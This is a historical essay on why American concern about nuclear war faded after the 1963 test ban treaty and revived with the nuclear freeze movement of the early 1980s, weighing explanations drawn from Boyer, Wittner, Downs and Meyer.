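Rose gives four reasons why so few people built shelters. They were expensive, they offered no protection from blast and heat, international tension eased, and people had moral qualms about saving only themselves. American Heritage puts most weight on morality and credits the clergy with ending the craze, but the dates do not fit this very well. Americans had ignored home shelters for years before anyone argued about shooting neighbors, and FHA-backed construction was higher in October, when the bishops attacked,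 than in September. In Northampton, religious people were more interested in building shelters than others were. The clergy may have made owners ashamed, but their criticism does not explain why most people never bought a shelter.

Bishop thinks Americans rejected the idea that survival should be something to buy. He has good evidence of their hostility to salesmen, some of whom posed as civil defense officials. A family on Long Island borrowed money for a $1,250 shelter from a firm that left it unfinished and disconnected its telephone. But people who write to the government about salesmen are more likely to be angry than those who just decide not to buy. Byrne's sales team heard more ordinary reasons. People said they couldn't afford a shelter, or would wait and see what happened in Berlin.

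The new scare of the Cuban missile crisis did not bring Byrne's customers back. The day after Kennedy announced that there were Soviet missiles in Cuba, Byrne cut the price of his model shelter by $100, put it on a truck and displayed it at shopping centers. Plenty of people came to look, but nobody bought it, and he eventually gave it away. Smith reports a survey of two Illinois communities during the crisis, in which 65% of residents said they had thought about the atomic bomb or fallout in the previous week, up from 28% that spring. Only about 4% had done anything for their safety or survival. With an attack possible within days, it was late to start digging a shelter, but even simple precautions were rare.

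In January 1963 the National Opinion Research Center showed a national sample a card listing eight issues, including fallout shelters. About 2% called shelters the most important issue, while twelve times as many chose the danger of a world war. Forty-one percent called shelters the least important, more than chose any other issue. Most people who feared a war evidently did not see shelters as the answer to it, though the survey does not show that Americans opposed shelters, since respondents had to call some issue the least important.

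By then Kennedy had changed his policy. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, who worked in the White House, advised him at Thanksgiving 1961 that shelter ownership had "turned ugly" and that he should present civil defense as community welfare. According to an editor's note to a reprint of McHugh's essay, Schlesinger later credited the essay with making Kennedy reconsider. The administration began to mark and stock shelter space in existing public buildings. It also proposed to pay schools, hospitals and other nonprofit institutions up to $25 for each new space in shelters holding at least fifty people. By comparison, a private shelter for six from one Sacramento company cost more than $800 per person.

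Congress declined to fund these grants. A full national program would have cost $20 billion to $30 billion by the estimates Rose cites, and it would have done little for the cities without blast protection. In an official history of civil defense, FEMA (1981) blames indifference among presidents and in Congress, and the tight budgets that followed. Most people told Gallup in 1960 that they wanted public shelters, but by 1963 hardly anyone considered them urgent, so a member who voted against the money probably risked few votes.

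## Why nuclear concern faded between 1963 and 1980

The movement against nuclear testing collapsed within months of its greatest success, the Senate's approval of the Partial Test Ban Treaty in September 1963. In January 1964, Eugene Rabinowitch wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that Americans' "acute concern and frantic search for solutions did not last long". The Student Peace Union disbanded that spring after only twenty-five delegates came to its convention. Boyer found that magazines lost interest too.

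Public concern about nuclear war was still very low at the end of the 1960s. In 1969, Gallup asked people for the "two or three most important problems" facing the nation. Vietnam came up in 63% of the answers and the danger of nuclear war in 2%, even though this question, unlike Gallup's usual one, let people name both.

Some public attention to the nuclear threat continued after the treaty. *Dr. Strangelove* and *Fail-Safe*, both films about accidental nuclear war, came out in 1964, and a peace conference in New York drew more than 2,000 people the following year. Boyer notes in *Fallout* that popular writers on Bible prophecy continued to find atomic war in Scripture throughout the 1960s and 1970s.

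### Who called it the big sleep

The name "the Big Sleep" seems to be Boyer's own. In July 1982 he gave a lecture with that title at the public library in Madison, Wisconsin, for a new teachers' group that supported the nuclear freeze. The name suited a campaigner because it implied that public concern could be revived. The phrase does not appear in the article he published two years later.

People noticed the lull in nuclear concern while it was happening. The Catholic magazine *Commonweal* deplored the public's lethargy about nuclear weapons in 1965, and the columnist Stewart Alsop later complained of "something like a conspiracy of silence". In 1973 a sociologist who had studied students' attitudes concluded that the atom bomb was "a dead issue". That spring the political scientist Rob Paarlberg published "Forgetting about the Unthinkable" in *Foreign Policy*, an essay Boyer cites as evidence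 of the decline. Its title plays on *Thinking about the Unthinkable*, by the strategist Herman Kahn. Several of these observers wanted the public to worry more and may have exaggerated its indifference, but their accounts agreed for a decade.

Paarlberg's title also suggests a distinction between forgetting a danger and deciding that it is smaller or that somebody competent is dealing with it. A reminder should renew concern among people who have merely forgotten the danger, but it may not worry those who have decided they have less reason to fear it.

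### The treaty and the appearance of progress

Boyer gives five reasons for the decline in concern. The danger seemed smaller, the weapons became harder to notice, atomic energy gained a friendlier image, nuclear strategy became baffling and comforting, and the Vietnam War and the New Left absorbed people who might have protested against nuclear weapons. He does not say how much each contributed. They did not all begin in 1963, so their dates help show which could have started the decline and which could only have prolonged it.

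Nuclear concern faded around the time the risk appeared to fall. Rabinowitch, writing three months after the Senate vote on the test ban treaty, attributed the shift in attention to the end of the Cuban crisis, the treaty and "vague signs of rapprochement" with Moscow. More agreements followed, and by 1975, 106 nations had signed the test ban and 99 had signed the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. But the arsenals kept growing. Jerome Spingarn, a disillusioned former adviser to the government's arms control agency, reported in 1974 that observers had begun to call superpower diplomacy "cosmetics". In The Daily Cardinal's 1998 interview *Paul Boyer, Fallout*, Boyer said that the treaties had given millions of Americans the sense that "this issue is under control".

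Some of the most convincing evidence that the test ban treaty eased fear of nuclear war comes from people who distrusted the government. Students for a Democratic Society (SDS) was the main campus organization of the New Left, a loose radical movement of the 1960s. Its 1963 manifesto, written soon after the test ban was announced, credited the Kennedy administration with "a deep desire to avoid general nuclear war". SDS expected the country's leaders to keep fighting small wars and subverting foreign governments, and decided to oppose that instead. If the treaty reassured SDS, it probably also reassured many Americans who were less suspicious of the government.

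This explanation has two difficulties. The share of Americans who expected a world war rose between 1963 and 1965, so the public did not feel safer every year. And few people can have followed the treaties closely, since Graham found that public awareness of nuclear weapons was about twice as high as awareness of arms control talks and agreements. Neither difficulty rules the explanation out, because a person could learn from a headline that the governments were talking, and could worry about a wider war in Asia without concluding that the test ban had failed.

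The 1963 test ban treaty did not end protest everywhere at once. Wittner's chapter *The Nuclear Threat Ignored* (1998) estimates that 200,000 people in thirteen countries joined antinuclear marches in the spring of 1962. By 1964, the year the Student Peace Union disbanded in the United States, there were half a million marchers in twenty countries. The difference may lie in the marchers' goals. The treaty gave the American campaign most of what it asked for, but British marchers wanted Britain to give up its own bomb, which it kept after signing.

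### Weapons nobody could see

Bernard Baruch warned in December 1946 that time "habituates us to existing conditions" until they seem less and less threatening. Boyer thinks the years after 1963 proved him right. Memories of Hiroshima were fading, officials played down civil defense, and underground tests gave television nothing to show. In 1967 the psychiatrist Jerome Frank wrote that people could not see, feel, taste or smell the missiles "and so we scarcely think of them". Boyer also blames the strategists' acronyms and the comfortable names of weapons such as Minuteman, Polaris and Hound Dog. He cites a later study that found eleven high school history textbooks treated the nuclear arms race sketchily or not at all.

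These changes happened at very different speeds. Testing moved underground all at once in 1963. Habituation and fading memory are slow, so they cannot explain why a movement disintegrated in a few months. They are also reversible, since the great fallout scare began more than seven years after Baruch spoke. The weapons' reassuring names explain even less, because they were already in use before concern faded. Polaris submarines were on patrol by the end of 1960, and the first Minuteman missiles went on alert during the Cuban crisis, when their name did not calm the public.

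The move to underground testing remains a plausible cause. It probably reduced concern more by ending news of explosions than by ending people's exposure, since fallout from earlier tests was still coming down.

Some activists and teachers tried to make the danger vivid again. In 1970 two sociologists at the University of Missouri showed their students *Hiroshima/Nagasaki*, a documentary that dwells on the victims' injuries, and tested their attitudes immediately afterward. The students had become more resistant to the idea of nuclear war. Boyer doubts that the effect lasted, and compares the students to drivers who slow down after passing a bad accident and then speed up again. He had no later test to support this, but the doubt is sensible for any study that measures attitudes only right after a screening.

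### Antimissile sites in the suburbs

The government unintentionally ran a much larger test of immediacy. In September 1967 it announced an antimissile system called Sentinel, whose nuclear-armed interceptors would destroy Chinese missiles in flight. Primack and von Hippel (1974), in *Advice and Dissent*, attribute the decision mainly to domestic politics and call Sentinel a "Republican-oriented system". The Joint Chiefs and powerful congressional committees were pressing President Johnson to build a system, and Richard Nixon had just threatened to use the old charge of a "missile gap" against him in the 1968 election. Nearly all the former presidential science advisers and weapons research directors had told Johnson not to build one.

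At first, few people outside Washington and the universities seemed to care. Hubert Humphrey, the Democratic candidate in 1968, chose not to campaign against a system his own administration had started.

Then the Army began looking for land for antimissile sites. According to Time, a pile driver woke residents of the Boston suburb of Lynnfield one night in the summer of 1968, and they learned that their town was to be the first of fifteen places with such sites. The Army Research and Development Newsmagazine's *Sentinel Site Set for Boston Area* (1968) describes a missile launching facility fourteen miles north of Boston and a second radar site twenty-two miles north, each on about 300 acres. In November the Army started test borings at five places around Chicago. According to Selk's *Sentinel in the Backyard* (1969), one was in the village of Westchester, Illinois, where a physicist from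 Argonne National Laboratory noticed the borings and tipped off the newspapers.

Residents held angry meetings that the Army's representatives could not calm. By mid-January 1969, Illinois congressman Sidney Yates was testifying at a House hearing (U.S. House of Representatives, *Sentinel Antiballistic Missile System*, 1969). In February the Defense Department halted land purchases and construction for Sentinel. On March 14 President Nixon announced much the same system under a new name, Safeguard, and moved the missiles away from the cities. Primack and von Hippel think he was obviously responding to suburban residents.

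The missiles, the supposed enemy and the public were the same in 1969 as in 1967, and the most visible change was where the missiles would go. This is good evidence that people could still become alarmed about nuclear weapons during the lull, though other changes may also have contributed. Time's *The ABM*, published in early 1969, listed the choice of sites first among the reasons an old argument had suddenly intensified, but it also cited a new administration, a new Congress and a defense budget that might be the last chance to stop construction. Prominent scientists had meanwhile taken their objections to Congress and the public.

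Neighbors resented losing desirable land, feared an accident, and thought that a missile base would make their town a special target. The last complaint reflected a fear of nuclear war, but people could share it without opposing the weapons. The Harvard Crimson called the local objections "more short-sighted but nonetheless valid" and suggested that a limited number of antimissile missiles might be acceptable if they stood far from any large city. Moving the missiles could satisfy people with these local objections.

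Rallies against the Safeguard missile defense system continued. The Senate approved it only narrowly in August 1969, and organizers of a 1970 demonstration at the North Dakota site expected about 2,000 people from five states. The suburban protests had given senators who already disliked the system a reason to fight it and an audience. But in 1969, just 2% of Americans named nuclear war as one of the country's main problems. The prospect of nearby missiles seems to have strongly motivated people who lived close to the proposed sites, but hardly anyone elsewhere.

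### Friendly atoms and reassuring experts

Enthusiasm for atomic power is the weakest of Boyer's explanations. He argues that hopeful images of the peaceful atom partly offset frightening images of the bomb. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission for most of the 1960s, promised cheap electricity, medical wonders, and power plants in "park-like settings" that would be almost an extension of nature. In a 1967 speech, President Johnson called nuclear power the key to a golden age. Seaborg said in a lecture that year that people need not fear their nuclear future, but he did not mention weapons.

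This evidence shows what the promoters of atomic power wanted people to feel. Boyer offers no survey linking hopes for atomic power to less fear of war, and the dates don't fit a lull that began in 1963. Eisenhower launched his Atoms for Peace program in 1953, just before the fallout scare, and it didn't prevent the scare. The power program gained momentum only in the mid-1960s, and thirty-seven plants were running by 1973. By the end of the 1970s, the plants were frightening people. Wittner says radioactive contamination from them helped revive the movement against nuclear weapons.

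Nuclear strategy may also have discouraged public concern. By the 1960s civilian experts at research institutes such as the RAND Corporation were analyzing it with computer simulations and game theory, and much of their work was secret. The political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote that the great questions of nuclear strategy could no longer be "the object of meaningful debate", because the public lacked the knowledge to judge them. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, promoted deterrence as official doctrine. In his account, each side would be safe once it could retaliate after absorbing a first strike. Protest seems less urgent if this is true, and Boyer adds that deterrence theorists thought campaigning for disarmament risked upsetting the balance. In 1968 *Business Week* credited such ideas when it wrote that living with the bomb was "less frightening than it once seemed".

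The two parts of this explanation are hard to reconcile. Boyer compares the public's grasp of strategy to a medieval peasant's grasp of Thomas Aquinas, and people cannot draw much comfort from a theory they have barely heard of. Perhaps they needed only its simplest idea, that nobody would dare to start a nuclear war, but they may not have fully accepted even that. *American Attitudes Toward the Soviet Union and Communism*, a review of polls, reports that by the late 1970s Americans thought the United States was militarily weaker than the Soviet Union and falling further behind. The public wanted superiority, and support for defense spending rose from 1973 to 1978. Someone who had accepted McNamara's theory would have cared less about who was ahead, as long as the United States could still retaliate.

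The timing also counts against deterrence theory as an explanation. McNamara gave his best-known account of deterrence in 1967, four years after the decline began. The educator Robert Hutchins was already asking in 1959 whether democracy could cope with the complexity of strategic planning, yet the movement against testing grew rapidly for several years after that. Deterrence theory may have helped some educated people stay calm in the later 1960s, but it cannot have caused the poor attendance at the Student Peace Union's convention.

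### Vietnam and the students who left

According to Boyer, the Vietnam War drew attention away from the bomb because the war was actually happening, while the missiles stayed in their silos. The war killed thousands of Americans, threatened students with the draft and appeared on television every night. Roy Licklider, who studied nuclear strategists, observed in 1971 that many people formerly concerned about nuclear policy had shifted their attention to the war.

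SANE, the largest of the test-ban organizations, turned its attention from nuclear weapons to the Vietnam War. At a board meeting in July 1966, disarmament, nuclear tests and the spread of nuclear weapons shared item 9 on an agenda otherwise devoted mainly to Vietnam. The board agreed that the war had to come first until it ended. Donald Keys, the executive director, wrote that SANE would much rather work on disarmament, "but is there any choice?" In 1967 Benjamin Spock and other leaders moved SANE closer to the militant wing of the antiwar movement, and Keys and the founding cochairman Norman Cousins resigned. Spock soon left too. Two years later SANE dropped the word "Nuclear" from its name.

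But Johnson's major escalation came in February 1965, and the first campus teach-in against the war came a month later. By then Rabinowitch had been lamenting the public's loss of interest for more than a year. A few activists did turn to Vietnam earlier. Students for Peace and Disarmament, at the University of Wisconsin, dropped the nuclear issue in the fall of 1963 to organize a rally about the war. But most Americans were not yet thinking much about it, so Vietnam better explains why the lull lasted than why it began.

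The New Left's quarrel with the older peace groups fits the early dates better. After SANE barred communists in 1960, many students formed their own organizations, some of which brought 5,000 people to Washington in February 1962 to demonstrate against the arms race. Todd Gitlin, one of the organizers, was president of SDS by the following year. SDS members admired the sit-ins of the civil rights movement and thought SANE was stuffy and autocratic. In 1963 and 1964 SDS sent organizers into poor neighborhoods, where they found that residents cared much more about garbage collection than about nuclear weapons. The young people who had made the test-ban movement lively therefore had other causes to work on as soon as the treaty was signed.

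They were a small part of the population, though. SDS had about 7,000 national members at its peak in 1968, and perhaps 40,000 more in local chapters. Their departure helps explain the collapse of student activism against the bomb, but it does little to explain why magazines and the wider public lost interest.

The dispute over the Sentinel antimissile system also counts against the strongest version of the Vietnam argument. Boyer writes that the war "absorbed nearly all the available protest energy" of peace activists, religious leaders and students. Yet residents of suburban Boston and Chicago protested against Sentinel in the winter of 1968–69, when more than half a million American troops were in Vietnam. Many of them may never have protested before. Evidently, people outside the peace movement still had energy to protest, and Sentinel roused them when the general danger of nuclear war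 had not.

Concern did not return promptly when the Vietnam War ended. American troops left in 1973 and Saigon fell in April 1975. That December the *Bulletin*'s editor, Samuel Day, still called public apathy perhaps the most ominous force pushing the world toward nuclear war, and in 1976 Cousins wrote that hardly anyone talked about the stockpiles anymore. Wittner is probably right that peace in Vietnam freed the peace groups to campaign against nuclear weapons again, but the delay of several years suggests that they still needed an event that would make the public listen.

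### Exhaustion, numbing and the attention cycle

Wittner agrees with Boyer about the treaty, détente and Vietnam, but adds that some activists were exhausted after a decade of campaigning and retreated into private life. This must be true of some of SANE's veterans, but it is less convincing for the students, whose union disbanded after only five years. Many of them went on to work for civil rights and then against the war.

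The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton proposed a deeper cause, which he called "psychic numbing". He had interviewed survivors of Hiroshima, who deadened their feelings to carry on, and he thought Americans facing the prospect of annihilation did the same. Boyer objects that the threat was constant, so it cannot by itself explain why people were active in 1961, passive in 1970 and active again in 1982. He makes the same objection to blaming the Pentagon and its contractors, who had been powerful since the early 1950s.

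Anthony Downs suggested in 1972 that public attention has a life cycle of its own. His article "Up and Down with Ecology" divides it into five stages, which *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) lists as follows:

1. The problem exists, but the public has not noticed it.
2. The public discovers it with alarm and is enthusiastic about solving it.
3. People realize what significant progress would cost.
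4. Interest gradually declines.
5. The problem enters a "post-problem" stage of much lower attention.

Downs attributes the fourth stage to discouragement, boredom and the wish to avoid threatening thoughts, and he expects a newer issue to arrive at the same time. Civil rights is a better candidate for that issue than Vietnam because the March on Washington took place in August 1963, the same month diplomats signed the test ban.

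Other parts of the cycle fit the nuclear case less well. Downs was writing about domestic problems, and in his sequence people become discouraged when they realize how much they would have to sacrifice for a solution. In 1963 Americans got a treaty that ended most new fallout and required no visible sacrifice. Their interest then fell abruptly rather than gradually, and many seem to have been relieved rather than discouraged.

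His last stage is more useful. Downs thought that institutions created while an issue was prominent would usually survive after the public moved on. The government founded its Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in September 1961, near the height of the second wave, and the agency survived to take part in the SALT negotiations. Its existence may even have made it easier to believe that the problem was being handled. Downs also expected "spasmodic recurrences of interest", and the fight over the antimissile sites fits that description. His model gives much less reason to expect the issue's return in the early 1980s, when it drew larger crowds than ever before.

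## How the nuclear freeze movement rose and fell, 1979 to 1987

The movement that ended the long lull began while Jimmy Carter was still president. Randall Forsberg, a defense researcher in Massachusetts, proposed a nuclear freeze to peace groups in 1979, and voters in the western part of the state endorsed it on the day Ronald Reagan won the presidency. Reagan's policies and his officials' remarks probably explain why the movement became so large, but they did not start it.

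### Alarm under Carter, then under Reagan

Several kinds of bad news arrived within about a year. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and NATO decided to base 572 American missiles in Europe to counter Soviet ones. The Senate never ratified SALT II, the next treaty limiting long-range weapons. In *A Force to be Reckoned With*, the historian Henry Maar adds that Carter pushed for the MX, a missile with ten warheads, and made limited nuclear war part of official strategy in a directive that leaked almost immediately.

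The effect of Three Mile Island is the hardest to judge, because a reactor accident does not make war more likely. But Mobilization for Survival, one of the groups that first heard Forsberg's proposal, wanted a three-year moratorium on both nuclear power and nuclear weapons. People who turned against reactors after the accident could therefore have come into contact with campaigners against the bomb.

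Reagan added a new bomber, a new submarine missile and the largest peacetime defense budget in American history. In August 1981 he announced that the country would produce neutron bombs, which kill mainly by radiation. His administration also talked about nuclear war in ways that made it sound tolerable:

- On October 16, 1981, a newspaper editor asked Reagan over lunch whether the superpowers could have a limited nuclear exchange. He began "I don't honestly know", according to Time's *Some loose talk triggers an avalanche of anxiety and accusation*, but went on to say he could imagine one "without it bringing either one of the major powers to pushing the button".
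- The next month Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, said that NATO's contingency plans included exploding a nuclear weapon as a "demonstration".
- In January 1982 the *Los Angeles Times* published an interview with Thomas K. Jones, a Pentagon official, who recommended digging a hole and covering it with doors and earth. "Everyone's going to make it if there are enough shovels to go around," he said.
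- Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, wrote in his first reports to Congress that American forces should be able to "prevail" in a nuclear conflict.

Meyer notes in *How to Save the World* that none of the basic ideas was new. Carter's directive had already provided for limited war, which strategists had debated since the 1950s. But few people read the strategists' work, and it was easy to understand a president who seemed unsure whether a nuclear war would spread.

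The government also revived civil defense, announcing a $4.2 billion program to plan the evacuation of more than 400 cities. In Washington, drivers with odd-numbered license plates were supposed to wait until those with even numbers had left. Time's *Dig a Hole* reports that Reagan budgeted $252 million for civil defense for the following year, an increase of 90%. Adjusted for inflation, that was little more than a quarter of what Kennedy had spent during the shelter craze. As in 1961, civil defense advice probably added to the alarm.

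By the end of Reagan's first year, more than half of Americans in one poll considered him a nuclear risk-taker. In a March 1982 *Newsweek* poll, a third thought his policies were increasing the chance of nuclear war.

### A proposal that needed no expertise

Forsberg had started out as a typist at a peace research institute in Stockholm. There she learned that talks on a complete test ban had failed in 1963 because the Americans wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviets would allow only three. She wondered, "Why not compromise on five?" Bradford Martin (2011), in *Calling to Halt*, thinks this experience shaped the evenhandedness of her later proposal.

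In 1979 the main peace groups were asking the United States alone to stop building nuclear weapons. Forsberg told them in December that if they asked both superpowers to stop, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you". According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, she then drafted the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", which her institute and three peace groups published in April 1980. The four-page document asked the United States and the Soviet Union to adopt "a mutual freeze on the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons". The freeze also covered missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to carry nuclear weapons, with reductions to come later.

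The proposal worked politically because people did not have to trust the Soviet Union, decide which missile was destabilizing or settle how many warheads were enough. Both sides would stop, and each could check on the other. The document instead gave a few large numbers: the superpowers had about 50,000 nuclear weapons, a fraction of which could destroy every city in the northern hemisphere, and they planned to build 20,000 more. A freeze on testing, production and deployment together also seemed to leave no obvious loopholes, unlike earlier agreements such as the test ban, which had moved explosions underground.

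The case for a freeze was partly technical. The physicists Feiveson and von Hippel wrote in *Physics Today* in January 1983 that the United States and the Soviet Union were both building accurate missiles designed to destroy the other's nuclear weapons. A government that expects to lose its missiles in a first strike has a reason to launch them on warning, which makes a false alarm more dangerous. A freeze would have stopped the newest of these weapons before either side deployed them. Most supporters probably never heard this argument, and they didn't need to follow it to support a freeze.

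Forsberg wanted the movement to be "very middle class". At its first national conference, in Washington in March 1981, some activists hoped to use the freeze to attack American militarism and intervention abroad, but the conference chose to focus on the freeze itself. The organizers put their headquarters in St. Louis rather than on the East Coast. They planned to win over peace groups first, then large organizations and the general public, before entering electoral politics.

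### From town meetings to Central Park

Without waiting for the plan, Randall Kehler, who had gone to prison for resisting the draft during the Vietnam War, led a campaign to put the freeze on the November 1980 ballot in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts. Wittner reports that it won in 59 of 62 towns. By Maar's count, these included 30 of the 33 communities that Reagan carried, so many people clearly saw no contradiction in voting for both.

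New England town meetings took up the freeze next, and in March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings voted for it. Cornwall considered it between agenda items on a new furnace for the firehouse and land for a parking lot. In Northfield it lost by one vote. A retired army colonel called it "pretty silly for us to be advising the country on foreign policy". Strategists had made much the same objection since the 1960s, but the freeze was simple enough that a town meeting could reasonably have an opinion on it.

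Professional groups helped make the campaign respectable. Helen Caldicott, an Australian pediatrician, revived Physicians for Social Responsibility, which distributed *The Last Epidemic*, a film about what a nuclear explosion would do to the San Francisco area. In April 1982, Roger Molander, who had worked on nuclear weapons for the National Security Council under three presidents, organized a week of lectures, films and vigils in 650 communities.

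All the major religious bodies except the fundamentalist denominations supported a freeze. The Catholic bishops worried the White House most, because Catholics had been important to Reagan's victory. In November 1982, 276 bishops debated a draft letter that condemned the arms race and called for resistance to "the rhetoric of 'winnable' nuclear wars". The television preacher Jerry Falwell attacked supporters as "freezeniks" in newspaper advertisements, but a Gallup poll found that evangelicals favored a freeze by more than three to one.

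On June 12, 1982, the campaign and its allies filled New York's Central Park. Martin puts the crowd at about 750,000, while Wittner and Maar say nearly a million. Even the lower number would make it the largest political rally in American history until then. Campaigners also delivered petitions with more than 2.3 million signatures to the American and Soviet missions to the United Nations.

That autumn ten states held referendums on the freeze. Wisconsin approved it in September, and eight of the other nine did in November, with only Arizona voting no. About 18 million people voted across the country, and 60% said yes. The result was much closer in California, where Proposition 12 won by 52% to 48%. Harold Willens, the millionaire who financed the California campaign, had insisted that the measure mention verification. He had also removed a demand to spend the savings on social programs,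 because polls suggested the demand might lose the measure nearly 10% of the vote. On the same day, Californians elected Pete Wilson, who opposed the freeze, to the Senate.

Willens's professional methods annoyed some volunteers. The campaign spent about $2 million on advertising, including a commercial in which Paul Newman and Jack Lemmon threatened each other with matches while standing in gasoline. One activist complained that this money did nothing to build networks that could produce a hundred letters to Congress at short notice. The margin was so narrow, though, that the advertisements may have decided the result.

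### The White House fights back

The administration took the freeze seriously. David Gergen, its communications director, later recalled a widespread view that the movement was "a dagger pointed at the heart of the administration's defense program". In the spring of 1982 the White House set up a group to oppose the freeze, with members from the CIA, the Pentagon and the State Department. Robert McFarlane, who ran the group, told its members to travel the country and speak against the freeze. Before the referendum in Wisconsin, White House staff telephoned and wrote to the governor, sent speakers and placed newspaper articles.

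Maar found internal memos in the Reagan Library showing that officials hoped to acquire some of the movement's appeal for the administration. In April 1982 one adviser, Red Cavaney, warned that it would be very difficult to neutralize the freeze completely and that deriding its supporters might be a mistake, because their beliefs were often moral. Another, James Cicconi, wanted the administration to use the word "freeze". That month Reagan began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and told protesters he was with them.

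Reagan also attacked the freeze campaign, saying in November 1982 that "foreign agents" had helped to start it. When reporters asked for evidence, he cited two *Reader's Digest* articles and a House committee report. The committee's chairman replied that the FBI and CIA had found "no evidence that the Soviets direct, manage, or manipulate the nuclear freeze movement", and a declassified FBI report supported the chairman's account the following March. That month Reagan told a convention of evangelicals that he would agree to a freeze "if only we could freeze the Soviets' global desires".

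This campaign failed to stop most of the referendums. It probably helped the president more by changing how he talked, since he could now say that everyone wanted to prevent nuclear war and disagreed only about how to do it.

### Broad support and little action

Five polls in 1983 found that an average of 72% supported a freeze and 20% opposed it, almost the same as in six polls the year before. Fiske cites 77% support for a mutual freeze, with few differences by sex, age, income or education, and notes that support for this kind of agreement had been steady since 1945. The freeze campaign therefore seems to have mainly organized existing support. In the *Newsweek* poll of March 1982, 60% favored a freeze although 43% had not heard of the campaign.

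Support for a freeze varied with the wording of the question. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *1982 Chicago Council Survey*, based on interviews with 1,547 adults late that year, offered three choices: stop building nuclear weapons only if the Soviets agreed, stop regardless, or keep building regardless. Just over half chose the first. In a *New York Times*/CBS poll, 72% supported a freeze, but roughly the same share opposed one that would leave the Soviet Union ahead.

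Reagan's military buildup may have helped the freeze movement by making a freeze acceptable to Americans who had wanted to catch up with the Soviet Union first. According to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, public demand for more military spending peaked in January 1981, when Reagan took office, and had fallen by about half by November. By late 1982, the largest group of Americans thought the United States and the Soviet Union were about equal militarily.

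War had also become a more prominent public concern. In 1978 hardly anyone named it as the country's biggest foreign policy problem, but in 1982 a quarter of the public named either war or the arms race, more than named any other foreign problem. The country was in a deep recession, however, and the public still considered unemployment the leading problem overall.

Fiske found that very few supporters did more than vote or tell a pollster they wanted a freeze. Even 2.3 million signatures came from only about one adult in seventy. According to Martin, the movement's own leaders thought their support was "a mile wide and an inch deep". Reagan's landslide in 1984 seems to confirm that the support was shallow, but it does not prove that people had stopped wanting a freeze. Voters could want one and still care more about jobs, as many in western Massachusetts presumably did in 1980.

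### Was the freeze naive?

Conservatives thought the simplicity that made the freeze popular also made it dangerous. The day after the November 1982 referendums, the Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982) argued that a freeze would make the Soviet advantage in long-range missiles and bombers permanent. By its count, the Soviet Union had deployed at least nineteen new or improved long-range missiles since 1971, and the United States only three. The Soviets also had 1.63 times as many missile launchers and bombers, and their missiles could carry 3.68 times as much weight.

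Freeze supporters replied that the two sides were roughly equal and already had far more weapons than they could use. The Heritage Foundation's figures partly support them, since the United States had about 9,000 warheads to the Soviet Union's 7,500. But the foundation also argued that the United States needed many weapons because a surprise attack might destroy most of its land-based missiles and nearly half its missile submarines. The underlying dispute was over how many weapons would have to survive to deter an attack, which warhead counts could not settle.

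Verification was a more practical problem. Herbert Scoville, an arms control expert who supported the freeze, said it was easier to check that everything had stopped than to check that one program had stayed below a ceiling. This is persuasive for test explosions and large missiles, because observing a single new one would reveal a violation, but less so for production. The Heritage Foundation pointed out that satellites could not show how many warheads a missile in its silo carried, or whether a factory was secretly making a few more. The Soviet Union had long refused to allow effective inspections on its territory.

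The best conservative argument against the freeze was that if the United States stopped building weapons, it would have less to trade for Soviet reductions. Moscow had agreed to limit antimissile systems in 1972, when the United States had a better one, and to discuss its missiles in Europe only after NATO decided to deploy its own. Freeze supporters answered that new weapons tended to provoke more new weapons, and that the freeze was only a first step. Both sides could be right, since a new weapon might help in one negotiation and still lead to another round of building later.

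Critics also called the movement one-sided and complained that peace groups had said little about the Soviet buildup of the late 1970s. The freeze proposal placed the same obligations on both countries, but American voters could pressure only their own government, so the campaign mostly opposed American weapons.

### The House votes for a freeze

Congress took up the freeze after local campaigners showed that it was popular. Representative Edward Markey of Massachusetts introduced a resolution in February 1982, and Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, followed in March. In August the House voted 204 to 202 to replace a freeze resolution with one that supported Reagan's position.

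The November elections brought in more supporters, but the House was still closely divided when it debated a new version of the resolution the following March. An amendment that would have let Reagan choose between a freeze and his own proposal for reductions failed by 215 votes to 209, according to Papers Past's *Decks cleared for N-arms freeze plea*. The House passed the resolution by 278 to 149 on May 4, 1983, after 42 hours of debate over six days.

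Opponents and waverers had heavily amended the resolution before the May vote. According to the summary in Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83* (1983), it asked negotiators to decide "when and how" to achieve a freeze, and let the United States continue to modernize and deploy nuclear weapons until it and the Soviet Union had ratified an agreement. A late amendment would have cancelled any freeze that did not lead to reductions within a set time. The resolution was also nonbinding. The day after the vote, Reagan called it "greatly improved" but still refused to support it. The amendments probably explain much of the difference between the narrow votes in March and the large majority in May.

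The vote on the MX missile was a better test of what the House would do. In December 1982 it had voted 245 to 176 to remove $988 million for the missile. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, credited the freeze movement with this defeat, which they called the first of its kind for a modern president. But Congress had only delayed the money, not cancelled the missile. On May 24, 1983, less than three weeks after endorsing a freeze, the House voted to go ahead with the MX. Members could evidently satisfy constituents who wanted a freeze without giving up the weapons it would have stopped.

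### Meyer's explanation from political opportunity

Small groups are always protesting, so Meyer attributes the timing of wider movements to political opportunity, meaning outside conditions that help a movement grow. Two especially important conditions are alarming changes in government policy and appeals for public help from experts or politicians who are losing the argument inside the government.

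The freeze fits this description well. The end of arms control and the talk of winning a nuclear war alarmed people, and many former insiders joined the opposition. Early supporters of Forsberg's proposal included Clark Clifford, a former secretary of defense, and William Colby, a former director of the CIA. Their support made it harder to dismiss the freeze as the work of pacifists. Meyer's theory also explains why the growth of the arsenals in the 1970s caused so little protest, since Washington and Moscow were still negotiating.

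If Meyer is right, protest should follow sharp changes in policy rather than changes in the number of weapons. It should also decline once institutions appear able to manage the danger, even if they have not met the movement's demands.

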